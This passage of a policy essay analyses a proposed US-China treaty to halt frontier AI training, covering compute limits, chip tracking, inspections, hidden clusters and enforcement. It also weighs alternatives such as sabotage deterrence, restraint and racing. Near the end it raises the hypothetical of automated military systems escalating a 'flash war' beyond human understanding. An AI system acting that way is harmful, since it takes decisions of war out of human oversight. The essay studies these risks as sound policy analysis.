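The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would organise inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to be able to bring in nearly everyone else, with sanctions if necessary. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

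The treaty's main limit is on training, the process that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers. The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

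These limits are low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again from scratch. That Chinese model, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same number of operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

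Companies could keep running their existing models, which is called inference. To check that they were doing nothing else, inspectors would first have to know where the chips were. Each country would therefore have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

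At these sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow down the connections between chips, because training usually needs chips to exchange much more data than inference does. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

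New chips should be easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC dominates production, and it depends on machines that only ASML makes. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, though this will probably become harder as China builds its own supply chain.

The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training a model across many small sites. Without this ban, people could build increasingly capable models while staying under the limit. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

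Research is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough that an intelligence service might be able to follow them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the authors acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach. The research ban would also cover teaching and publishing, and American courts might not accept that.

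A country that suspected another could ask for a surprise inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. A government that used its veto would look guilty, although it might only be protecting an unrelated military secret.

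### What a hidden cluster could do

The largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored is 16 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, one H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that they reach half of this speed. The whole cluster then performs

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

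At that rate, the cluster would pass the 10²² threshold for inspection in about a week and reach the 10²⁴ limit in about two years (6.3 × 10⁷ seconds). With 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, it would take four years to reach the limit.

The limit on further training of existing models is much less secure. The rule on chips does little to enforce it, because the cluster could perform 10²³ operations in 73 days.

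Larger clusters would exceed the treaty's training limit sooner, but they would be easier to find. The third column below shows how long a training run 1,000 times the limit would take. That size is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | When inspectors should have found all larger clusters |
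|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

If a decisive advantage required a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a country would need something like 100,000 chips to finish it within a few months. The chips alone would use about 70 megawatts, and satellites could detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

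Small breaches would be much harder to prevent. A cluster of slightly fewer than 1,000 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, but the timetable gives inspectors until day 100 to find it. Some countries would also breach the treaty unintentionally, because it requires them to declare every covered cluster within 120 days, while its drafters expect the smallest ones to take two years to track down.

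Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Most of these chips may be used for ordinary commercial work, but American officials would want to know where they are before agreeing to a halt.

### What else inspectors would learn

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspections like these could work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would have to look very closely to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspections that close would reveal much else about both.

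Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear power. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's conventional forces, which is partly why governments accepted such inspections. Checking a large AI model might mean seeing its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

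Their argument builds on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), in which Coe and Vaynman asked why countries seldom agree to limit weapons even though limits would save them money, a question close to Fearon's puzzle about war. Fear of secret cheating explains only part of this, because a country can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn how to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected country much less safe, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

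Iraq is their clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Other countries therefore never became confident that he had given up his weapons programmes, and this doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

Coe and Vaynman also work out when a country would keep to an agreement. Leaving aside the lower weight that states give to later payoffs, it complies if

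[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for complying, which the country loses if the deal ends. G is what the country gains if the programme succeeds, and k is what the programme costs.

A country might weigh a banned programme that costs 5 and has a 10 per cent chance of success against a reward of 100 for complying. If success is worth 300, the country complies as long as the chance of detection is at least 17 per cent. If success is worth 900, that chance must be at least 83 per cent. If success is worth more than 1,050, the country cheats even if detection is certain, because the programme might succeed before anyone can respond.

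A decisive advantage might be a prize of that size, though probably not if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive.

Katzke and Futerman accept that governments could not control AI in general this way, but they think superintelligence is different. With current methods, a project to build it would be too large to hide, and since nobody has a superintelligence yet, no economy or army depends on one. They suggest that countries could protect most of their secrets by keeping training clusters apart from the data centres that run military AI.

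The largest projects do seem easy to recognise, at least for now. A ban on all large training runs would also spare inspectors from telling military models from civilian ones. But many businesses and government agencies depend on the chips that might be used to build superintelligence, even though no economy depends on superintelligence itself. The treaty would allow less physical access to data centres that are sensitive for national security, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

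In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that large data centres are harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier than biotechnology, where the same tank might hold beer or a biological weapon. He warns that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in a site's records may also reveal how a company schedules its experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A government that fears this will hand over less information. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country will demand more access, which will look even more like spying.

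Daley's remedy is equipment that reports only whether a country is complying, and that lets the country check what has been passed on. He isn't sure it can work against a hostile government. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, would require the technical body to give everything it collected to both the American and Chinese governments. This would reassure each government about the other, but it would also give each a detailed list of the other's data centres.

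Chips that could prove how they had been used might eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designing such chips would take two to five years, and producing them or altering old chips would take longer. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access, so a halt that started soon would have to begin with the most intrusive form of inspection.

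Governments have often settled for limits they can check from outside. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They agreed instead on a treaty that allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect without inspectors. Between the world wars, according to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers had the most success limiting large warships, because spies could count them.

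A halt might similarly shrink to a ban on training runs in data centres large enough for satellites to find. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave a lot of room for cheating. A hidden cluster of just under 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly 100 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

### How much inspection is enough

In the first section's worked example, B gains by attacking if its losses would be less than 450q − 50. During a halt, q is B's estimate of the chance that A is secretly breaking out, or rushing to develop the forbidden capability. If q is 0.05, the result is negative, so B can't gain by attacking. If q is 0.3, B gains if its losses would be less than 85. At that threshold, B probably wouldn't gain from open war, but it could from a covert cyberattack.

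The dividing line is a suspicion of one in nine, and inspections well short of perfect could still bring B's suspicion below it. If B's suspicion starts at 30 per cent and inspectors who would catch a secret project 90 per cent of the time find nothing, B should lower its estimate to about 4 per cent. Inspectors who would catch 71 per cent of such projects would be just good enough. If B's suspicion started at 60 per cent, inspectors would have to catch about 92 per cent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that verification does not have to be very reliable, unless the two countries start out deeply suspicious.

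But inspectors will sometimes find things that are hard to explain, such as missing chips or a factory that uses too much electricity. If B's estimate is 4 per cent and it then sees a sign that is five times as likely if A is cheating, the estimate rises to about 18 per cent. Attacking is now worthwhile for B if it would lose less than about 29 by doing so. If A then blocks an inspection, which B thinks is three times as likely if A is cheating, the estimate reaches 39 per cent and the limit rises to about 126. After these two ambiguous events, B has more reason to attack than it had before the inspections began.

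An agreement therefore has to clear up false alarms quickly as well as catch cheating. MIRI's treaty gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts should test monitoring methods together before either government takes a position on a treaty. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

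Detection also has to come early. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost four months, which is probably long enough for the other country to notice and respond.

### What could weaken a halt over time

That warning time would shrink as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If this continued for five years, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would need 1/243 as many, and a cluster of 1,000 chips could train it in 48 days instead of 32 years.

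If the research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same cluster would still need about four years. A halt lasting decades would therefore depend heavily on the research ban, the part inspectors would find hardest to check. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

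Another weakness is that the treaty's limits on training do not cover existing models. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The limits also do not cover ways users can get more out of a model without training it, such as writing better instructions or letting it work on a problem for longer.

Existing models may also be able to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so their treaty could concentrate on training. That assumption is now out of date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. Inspectors would now have to check what existing models were working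 on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. That would be much more intrusive, since companies and governments use the same models for confidential work.

The most capable models may not be public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. MIRI's treaty requires a register of chips but not of models. During a halt, China would not know how large an American lead it had agreed to preserve, and the United States could not be sure that China had no secret models. A model fits on ordinary storage devices, so satellites could not detect it.

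The two countries could declare their strongest internal models and test them jointly, but neither could prove that it had declared them all. This is a good reason to start a halt before secret models get much further ahead of public ones.

### Limiting ability instead of computing power

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed another kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on how far their models could exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

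Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Perplexity would reflect some efficiency improvements that a compute cap would not capture. For example, a better training method might produce a model that predicted text better after the same number of operations.

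Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Such training could make a model better at finding security flaws, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A compute cap would at least count the operations used in that training.

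Measuring a model's perplexity would also be little use for finding a secret project, because nobody can test a model until it exists, and a government that had trained one illegally would not hand it over. Chips and power lines, by contrast, are visible before training is finished.

The two measures could still work together. MIRI's technical body could test models that companies had trained legally. If the models' perplexity kept falling while the number of operations stayed the same, that would suggest forbidden research was continuing and the limits were too high. But OpenAI's proposal would let companies keep advancing as long as their safeguards were good enough, so it is not a halt. Those safeguards would not reassure a rival that feared being overpowered.

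### Whether enforcement would bring back the danger of war

If a country broke MIRI's treaty, the others could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain what it was doing and stop once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as a provocation.

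Scher and colleagues think being open about force would deter cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need very little enforcement, because governments that understood the danger of a race would not want to restart one.

The threat of force might work against a small country, but between the United States and China it would recreate much of the danger of war that a halt is meant to remove. Even if Chinese leaders had signed the agreement, they would be very unlikely to accept an American missile strike on a Chinese data centre as routine law enforcement.

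The treaty also sets a low threshold for using force. It presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run smaller than DeepSeek-V3's could give another country legal grounds to attack. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

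Besides running secret projects, a country could openly expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it had declared. With a million H100s, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 12 days. To make this harder, the treaty would gather chips at known sites, partly so that other countries could disable them. That is almost the opposite of RAND's advice to disperse and harden data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack them.

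In the version of the example where an attack may fail, B gains by attacking if its losses would be less than 450(q − f) − 50, where f is the chance that A gets its decisive advantage despite the attack. If q is 0.3 and f is 0.15, the limit is 17.5. If all of A's chips are at known sites and f falls to zero, the limit rises to 85. Because the treaty would make attacks more effective, it would have to reduce suspicion enough to compensate.

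Before leaving the agreement, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Neither great power seems likely to do this, especially if it was leaving because it thought the other was cheating. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches as an option, which would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make a breakout much harder, but in a crisis over Taiwan each side would fear losing AI systems that its economy relied on, and might be tempted to use its own switch first.

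Enforcement could also start a war with a country outside the treaty. If Russia refused to join and began a large project, the treaty would authorise the United States or China to attack a nuclear power.

A milder response to cheating is to start training again. If B suspected a breakout and put q at 0.3, but could bring it down to 0.1 by restarting its own programme, it would no longer gain by attacking, even if the attack did it no harm. This works only if B finds out early and has kept its chips and engineers ready, and those preparations might worry A. Restarting would also bring back the race, though that is much better than a war.

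How a country responds to cheating could decide whether a halt makes war less likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance over ten years that one country catches the other cheating, or wrongly thinks it has. If it responds by attacking, and one attack in five leads to war, the halt carries a 2 per cent risk of war. If it responds by resuming training, and that leads to war one time in 20, the risk is 0.5 per cent. RAND's researchers think the chance of a preventive war is low even without a halt. If it is about 3 per cent, a halt enforced by attacks would remove only a third of that risk, while one enforced by resuming training would remove most of it. The United States and China would therefore probably be safer if they left force out of any agreement with each other.

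## Proposals to keep the peace without a halt

The risk of war is a good reason for a halt only if no easier policy would reduce that risk as much. A halt would delay many of AI's benefits and need intrusive inspections. Researchers have proposed at least four alternatives. Governments could threaten to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, promise not to use a decisive advantage, make themselves harder to attack, or race their rivals to develop AI. Each depends on what rivals believe and can observe, and some would fail more dangerously than a halt.

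### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to keep the peace by making a bid for dominance look futile. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a superintelligence would endanger other countries whether or not its makers controlled it, because a government could use it to dominate rivals and an uncontrolled system could harm everyone. Great powers would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to producing one, and a government that expected this would not start such a project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the argument as a forecast of what frightened states will do. If the forecast is right, American companies face the threat of sabotage whether or not Washington adopts MAIM as policy.

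The possible attacks escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage, to find out what its rival was building. It could then secretly spoil a training run, openly attack data centres or their power supply through computer networks, and finally use physical force against them. The step above that is a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

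MAIM has some advantages over a halt. Nobody has to sign anything, and companies can keep developing and selling AI as long as they don't appear to be making a bid for dominance.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the idea the same month, and Mazarr has since restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. David Abecassis, who helped to draft MIRI's treaty, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have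 also criticised MAIM over its red lines, the visibility of AI projects, the credibility of its threats and the danger of escalation.

Sabotage deters a country only if it is very likely to work. Suppose a project costs 60 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 450, so it is worth 270 on average if nobody interferes. The country will drop the project only if its rival is more than about 78 per cent likely to stop it. A rival with a 90 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, and a 90 per cent chance of then stopping it, would have an 81 per cent chance overall, which is enough. If both chances were 80 per cent, the project would still be worth about 97, more than its cost, and the country would go ahead. Fear of a wider war would make the country more cautious, but would also make its rival less willing to attack.

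The lack of a clear red line also creates the opposite danger, that a government attacks needlessly. Suppose each government reviews the other's progress every month, and each time has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its rival is making a bid for dominance. Over three years, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will make this mistake. Inspectors can check the limit in MIRI's treaty, 10²⁴ operations, but identifying a "bid for dominance" requires a judgement about what a project will lead to.

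One possible red line is the use of AI to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that at least one leading company had crossed it by November 2026, but there is no public sign that China has tried to destroy that company's data centres. Beijing may draw the line at a later stage, or it may not have noticed. Either way, an American company could not learn from this where the real line was.

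Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets is strong against bombing but much weaker against covert sabotage, since a saboteur may need to spoil only the training run that matters. However, covert sabotage makes a poor threat. To deter a rival, a government has to convince the rival that the sabotage would work, but if the government reveals how it would get into the rival's systems, the rival will block that access.

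Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because under it governments would promise to strike first against a country that has not attacked anyone.

In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim, according to Patell and Guest, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is superintelligence). This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on goodwill. If governments will sabotage each other anyway, they may as well agree on which kinds of sabotage are tolerable. The reply is weaker against supporters of a halt, because inspectors would check what a rival was building, so nobody would have to trust its intentions.

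MAIM and a halt both need an agreed limit and a way to tell whether a country has passed it. Two governments that had both would already have settled much of what they would need to negotiate for a halt. Under a halt, they could respond to a violation by resuming their own training, whereas under MAIM they would respond with an attack, and an attack that went wrong could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

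### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep developing powerful AI but convince its rivals that it would never use the technology to threaten their survival, a policy they call restraint. They argue that restraint would be in America's own interest, since a preventive war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They point out that American governments sometimes designed their nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning a war.

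Such a promise is hard to believe because of the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two parts. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might do little to restrain it once it had a decisive advantage. The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change.

A government can try to make a promise believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest call this a costly signal. They consider four kinds of cost and ask whether an aggressive government would accept them as readily as a peaceful one.

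| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Would an aggressive government also accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, unless breaking the pledge costs more than domination is worth |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI follow such a pledge | Yes |
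| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | Yes |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, unless the assets are worth more than domination |

Sunk and installment costs don't work as signals of peaceful intent because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. It can bear these costs, wait until it has a decisive advantage, and then attack.

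In the first section's worked example, a country that gained a decisive advantage would take all of the later 900 instead of half, so it would gain 450 by breaking its promise. Losing 30 in reputation would not stop it, but losing a deposit of 500 would. If AI then made the later stakes ten times as large, the country would gain 4,500 by breaking its promise, and the deposit would no longer be enough. A government could put down a far larger deposit at the start, but American voters would probably not accept that.

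Changes of leadership weaken the promise further. Suppose Chinese leaders are 95 per cent sure that the current American president would keep it, and 80 per cent sure of each of the next three presidents. The chance that all four would keep it is then about 49 per cent. If Chinese leaders expected to catch up before the end of the next presidency, only two presidents would matter, and the chance would be 76 per cent. Promises of restraint are therefore more useful if the advantage will be temporary.

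Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower a rival. For example, American developers could build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities or that reliably refused to help. Such a guarantee would not depend on who was president, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. China would have to check every powerful system it knew about and be satisfied that there were no secret ones. The guarantee would also have to cover any later systems that the AI helped to build. It would have to cover the AI's other inventions too, because a system that refused to design weapons might still discover something that engineers could turn into a weapon.

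A guarantee of this kind would therefore need at least as much inspection as a halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt mostly have to detect large training runs, which is much easier than finding out everything a model can do.

Some milder measures would be easier to adopt. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger say in decisions to use force. The details would matter, because one past bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could exclude an attack by AI systems, which might involve no troops and be over in a day.

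Such measures might also alarm the people they were meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

Patell and Guest describe a few much more ambitious mechanisms, which they don't expect the United States to accept today. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or arrange for its military data centres to shut down if it struck first. The automatic shutdown has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But anyone who could fool the sensors that detect a first strike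 could trigger the shutdown, and a country with a decisive advantage might take its chips back from the host.

A promise of restraint does not have to be completely convincing. In the worked example, B does not attack if it puts the chance of being overpowered below one in nine. If B is 90 per cent sure that a decisive advantage is possible and 90 per cent sure that A will get one, it holds back only if it thinks the chance that A would use the advantage is below about 14 per cent. If B is only 50 per cent sure of each, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent. A promise of restraint would therefore become less reassuring as a decisive advantage came to look more likely.

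A broken promise of restraint would be worse than a broken halt. If one country broke a halt and the other noticed in time, both would probably start racing again, perhaps with one some months ahead. If the United States broke a promise of restraint, it would already have a decisive advantage, and China could do very little about it.

The less demanding measures would still be worth taking alongside a halt, because a rival that worried less about American intentions would also be less alarmed by a missing shipment of chips. These measures would have to cover companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest note that when Google DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw its abilities as an extension of American state power.

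### Making an attack less worthwhile

A government can also try to prevent an attack without changing its rival's view of its intentions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on an AI programme: protecting it so that an attack would fail, threatening to punish the attacker, or reassuring and rewarding the rival so that it prefers peace.

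Protection could include hiding data centres, hardening them and building spare ones. Unlike a threat, protection doesn't depend on anyone's promises, but a government and its companies have to pay for it in advance and cover every weak point. It is also less useful against cheap attacks. If stopping a rival is worth 450, an attack with only a 1 per cent chance of success is worth trying if it costs less than 4.5. A bombing campaign would cost far more than that, but a cyberattack might cost less.

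Punishment is cheaper to prepare, because both countries already have large armed forces. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large attack on either country's data centres, but a threat of nuclear war over one ruined training run would be hard to believe. Retaliating in kind may not work either. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning the race would lose much more than a rival with a 10 per cent chance if each destroyed the other's main project. Mueller compares this to the rival trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something the rival valued more than its AI programme, and know who had attacked it.

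Mueller illustrates the need for reassurance with Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse. He suggests that Chinese leaders might make a similar judgment if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race. Joint projects, openness and shared technology could make peace look better to them, and Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. But rivals usually judge a country by its actions, so friendly statements would do little to reassure them if its government were racing as hard as it could.

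These approaches can conflict. For example, a government that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure its rival can't also fully protect them. Mueller favours measures that avoid this conflict, such as better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy based mostly on protection. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. Their aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave the government with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win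 the race or slow it down.

Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress, and the United States would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Above all, the United States would prepare the whole of society for AI-related attacks and accidents, with better cyber defences, stronger infrastructure, and plans to keep working during disruption.

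Mazarr's proposal rests on his belief that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, neither country will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. The cryptographic findings of December 2026 only partly fit this view. They were confined to one field, as he would expect, but they came without visible warning, which suggests that some of the steps will be large.

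If AI develops gradually, Mazarr's plan is attractive, since the United States could begin most of it without China's agreement or any inspections. But a sudden leap would severely strain the plan, because a promise not to attack would be least reliable when a country thought it was about to lose everything. Mazarr recognises that perceptions could change, and he hopes that resilience would absorb the shock.

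In the version of the worked example where an attack may fail, suppose B puts its chance of being overpowered at 60 per cent. Even an attack with no downside for B is then pointless if A's programme has at least a 49 per cent chance of succeeding despite it. A can therefore prevent an attack without being invulnerable. However, B is still just as afraid of being overpowered and can do less about it. It might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, steal A's models or race harder, whereas a halt that B could verify would reduce its fear.

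Resilience does more for peace if the country that is behind also has it. If Chinese leaders were confident that their nuclear forces and communications would survive anything American AI could produce, they would have much less to fear from losing the race. An American government that wanted to avoid war might therefore have to welcome some Chinese efforts to protect those forces, or at least not try to defeat them, which many people in Washington would find hard to accept.

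If protection failed, the harm would depend on how it failed. A successful cyberattack on a well-prepared country might set its work back by a few months. But if the rival had grown more afraid for years while those defences were in place, a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, could become much more dangerous.

### Racing for a safe lead

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should race. He argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in contention. He says the United States and its allies could use some of their lead to make the technology safe if they were well ahead,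 but that nobody could stop to fix problems in a close race.

A large lead could plausibly help prevent accidents by leaving time for safety work. If the final safety work took six months, a country with a nine-month lead could finish it and stay ahead, while one with a four-month lead could not. But Katzke and Futerman object that such a large lead could also provoke a Chinese attack.

Aschenbrenner sees this danger and proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. This proposal has the same weakness as restraint, because the United States would be making its promise just as it became able to break it without punishment. China might accept because it had no better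 choice, but the United States would first have to get through the months before the offer without being attacked.

A mutual halt is a deal offered earlier, while China could still catch up or retaliate effectively. Such a deal would be easier to believe, but the United States would get less from it because China would demand more.

The lead might also disappear. In 2025, Miles Brundage cited a RAND finding that the leading AI companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. If China stole a nearly finished model, the United States would lose the time it had meant to spend on safety. It would then be in the close race that Aschenbrenner wants to avoid, and both countries would have a more dangerous technology.

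### Racing to end the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps wants to move fast for a different reason, to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. Her example of the danger is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help keep the peace. She imagines governments using it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and whether a small conflict would spread. Countries would keep their own systems but test them with common methods, so their leaders might at least agree on the likely results of a move. She assumes governments could estimate their rivals' progress from published tests and from the size and energy use of their data centres.

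Her nuclear example partly undermines her argument. The United States had the bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949, so most of the crises she lists happened after the weapon had arrived. If AGI followed the same pattern, reaching it sooner would start the dangerous period earlier but not necessarily shorten it.

More transparency could also increase the risk of a preventive attack. In the worked example, B would not attack if it thought A had a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, even if war caused it no losses. If the race became transparent enough for B to learn the truth, there would be a 10 per cent chance of it learning that A is about to win. B would then accept losses of up to 400 to prevent that, because better information does not remove the commitment problem.

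It is also unclear whether AGI would be good at predicting wars. Mueller thinks this may be among the hardest problems for it, because so many things affect a decision to fight and there are so few past cases to learn from.

Brundage objects to the race itself. He points out that some companies once held a new model back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage thinks governments in a hurry would behave similarly. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates out of control before any leader understands it.

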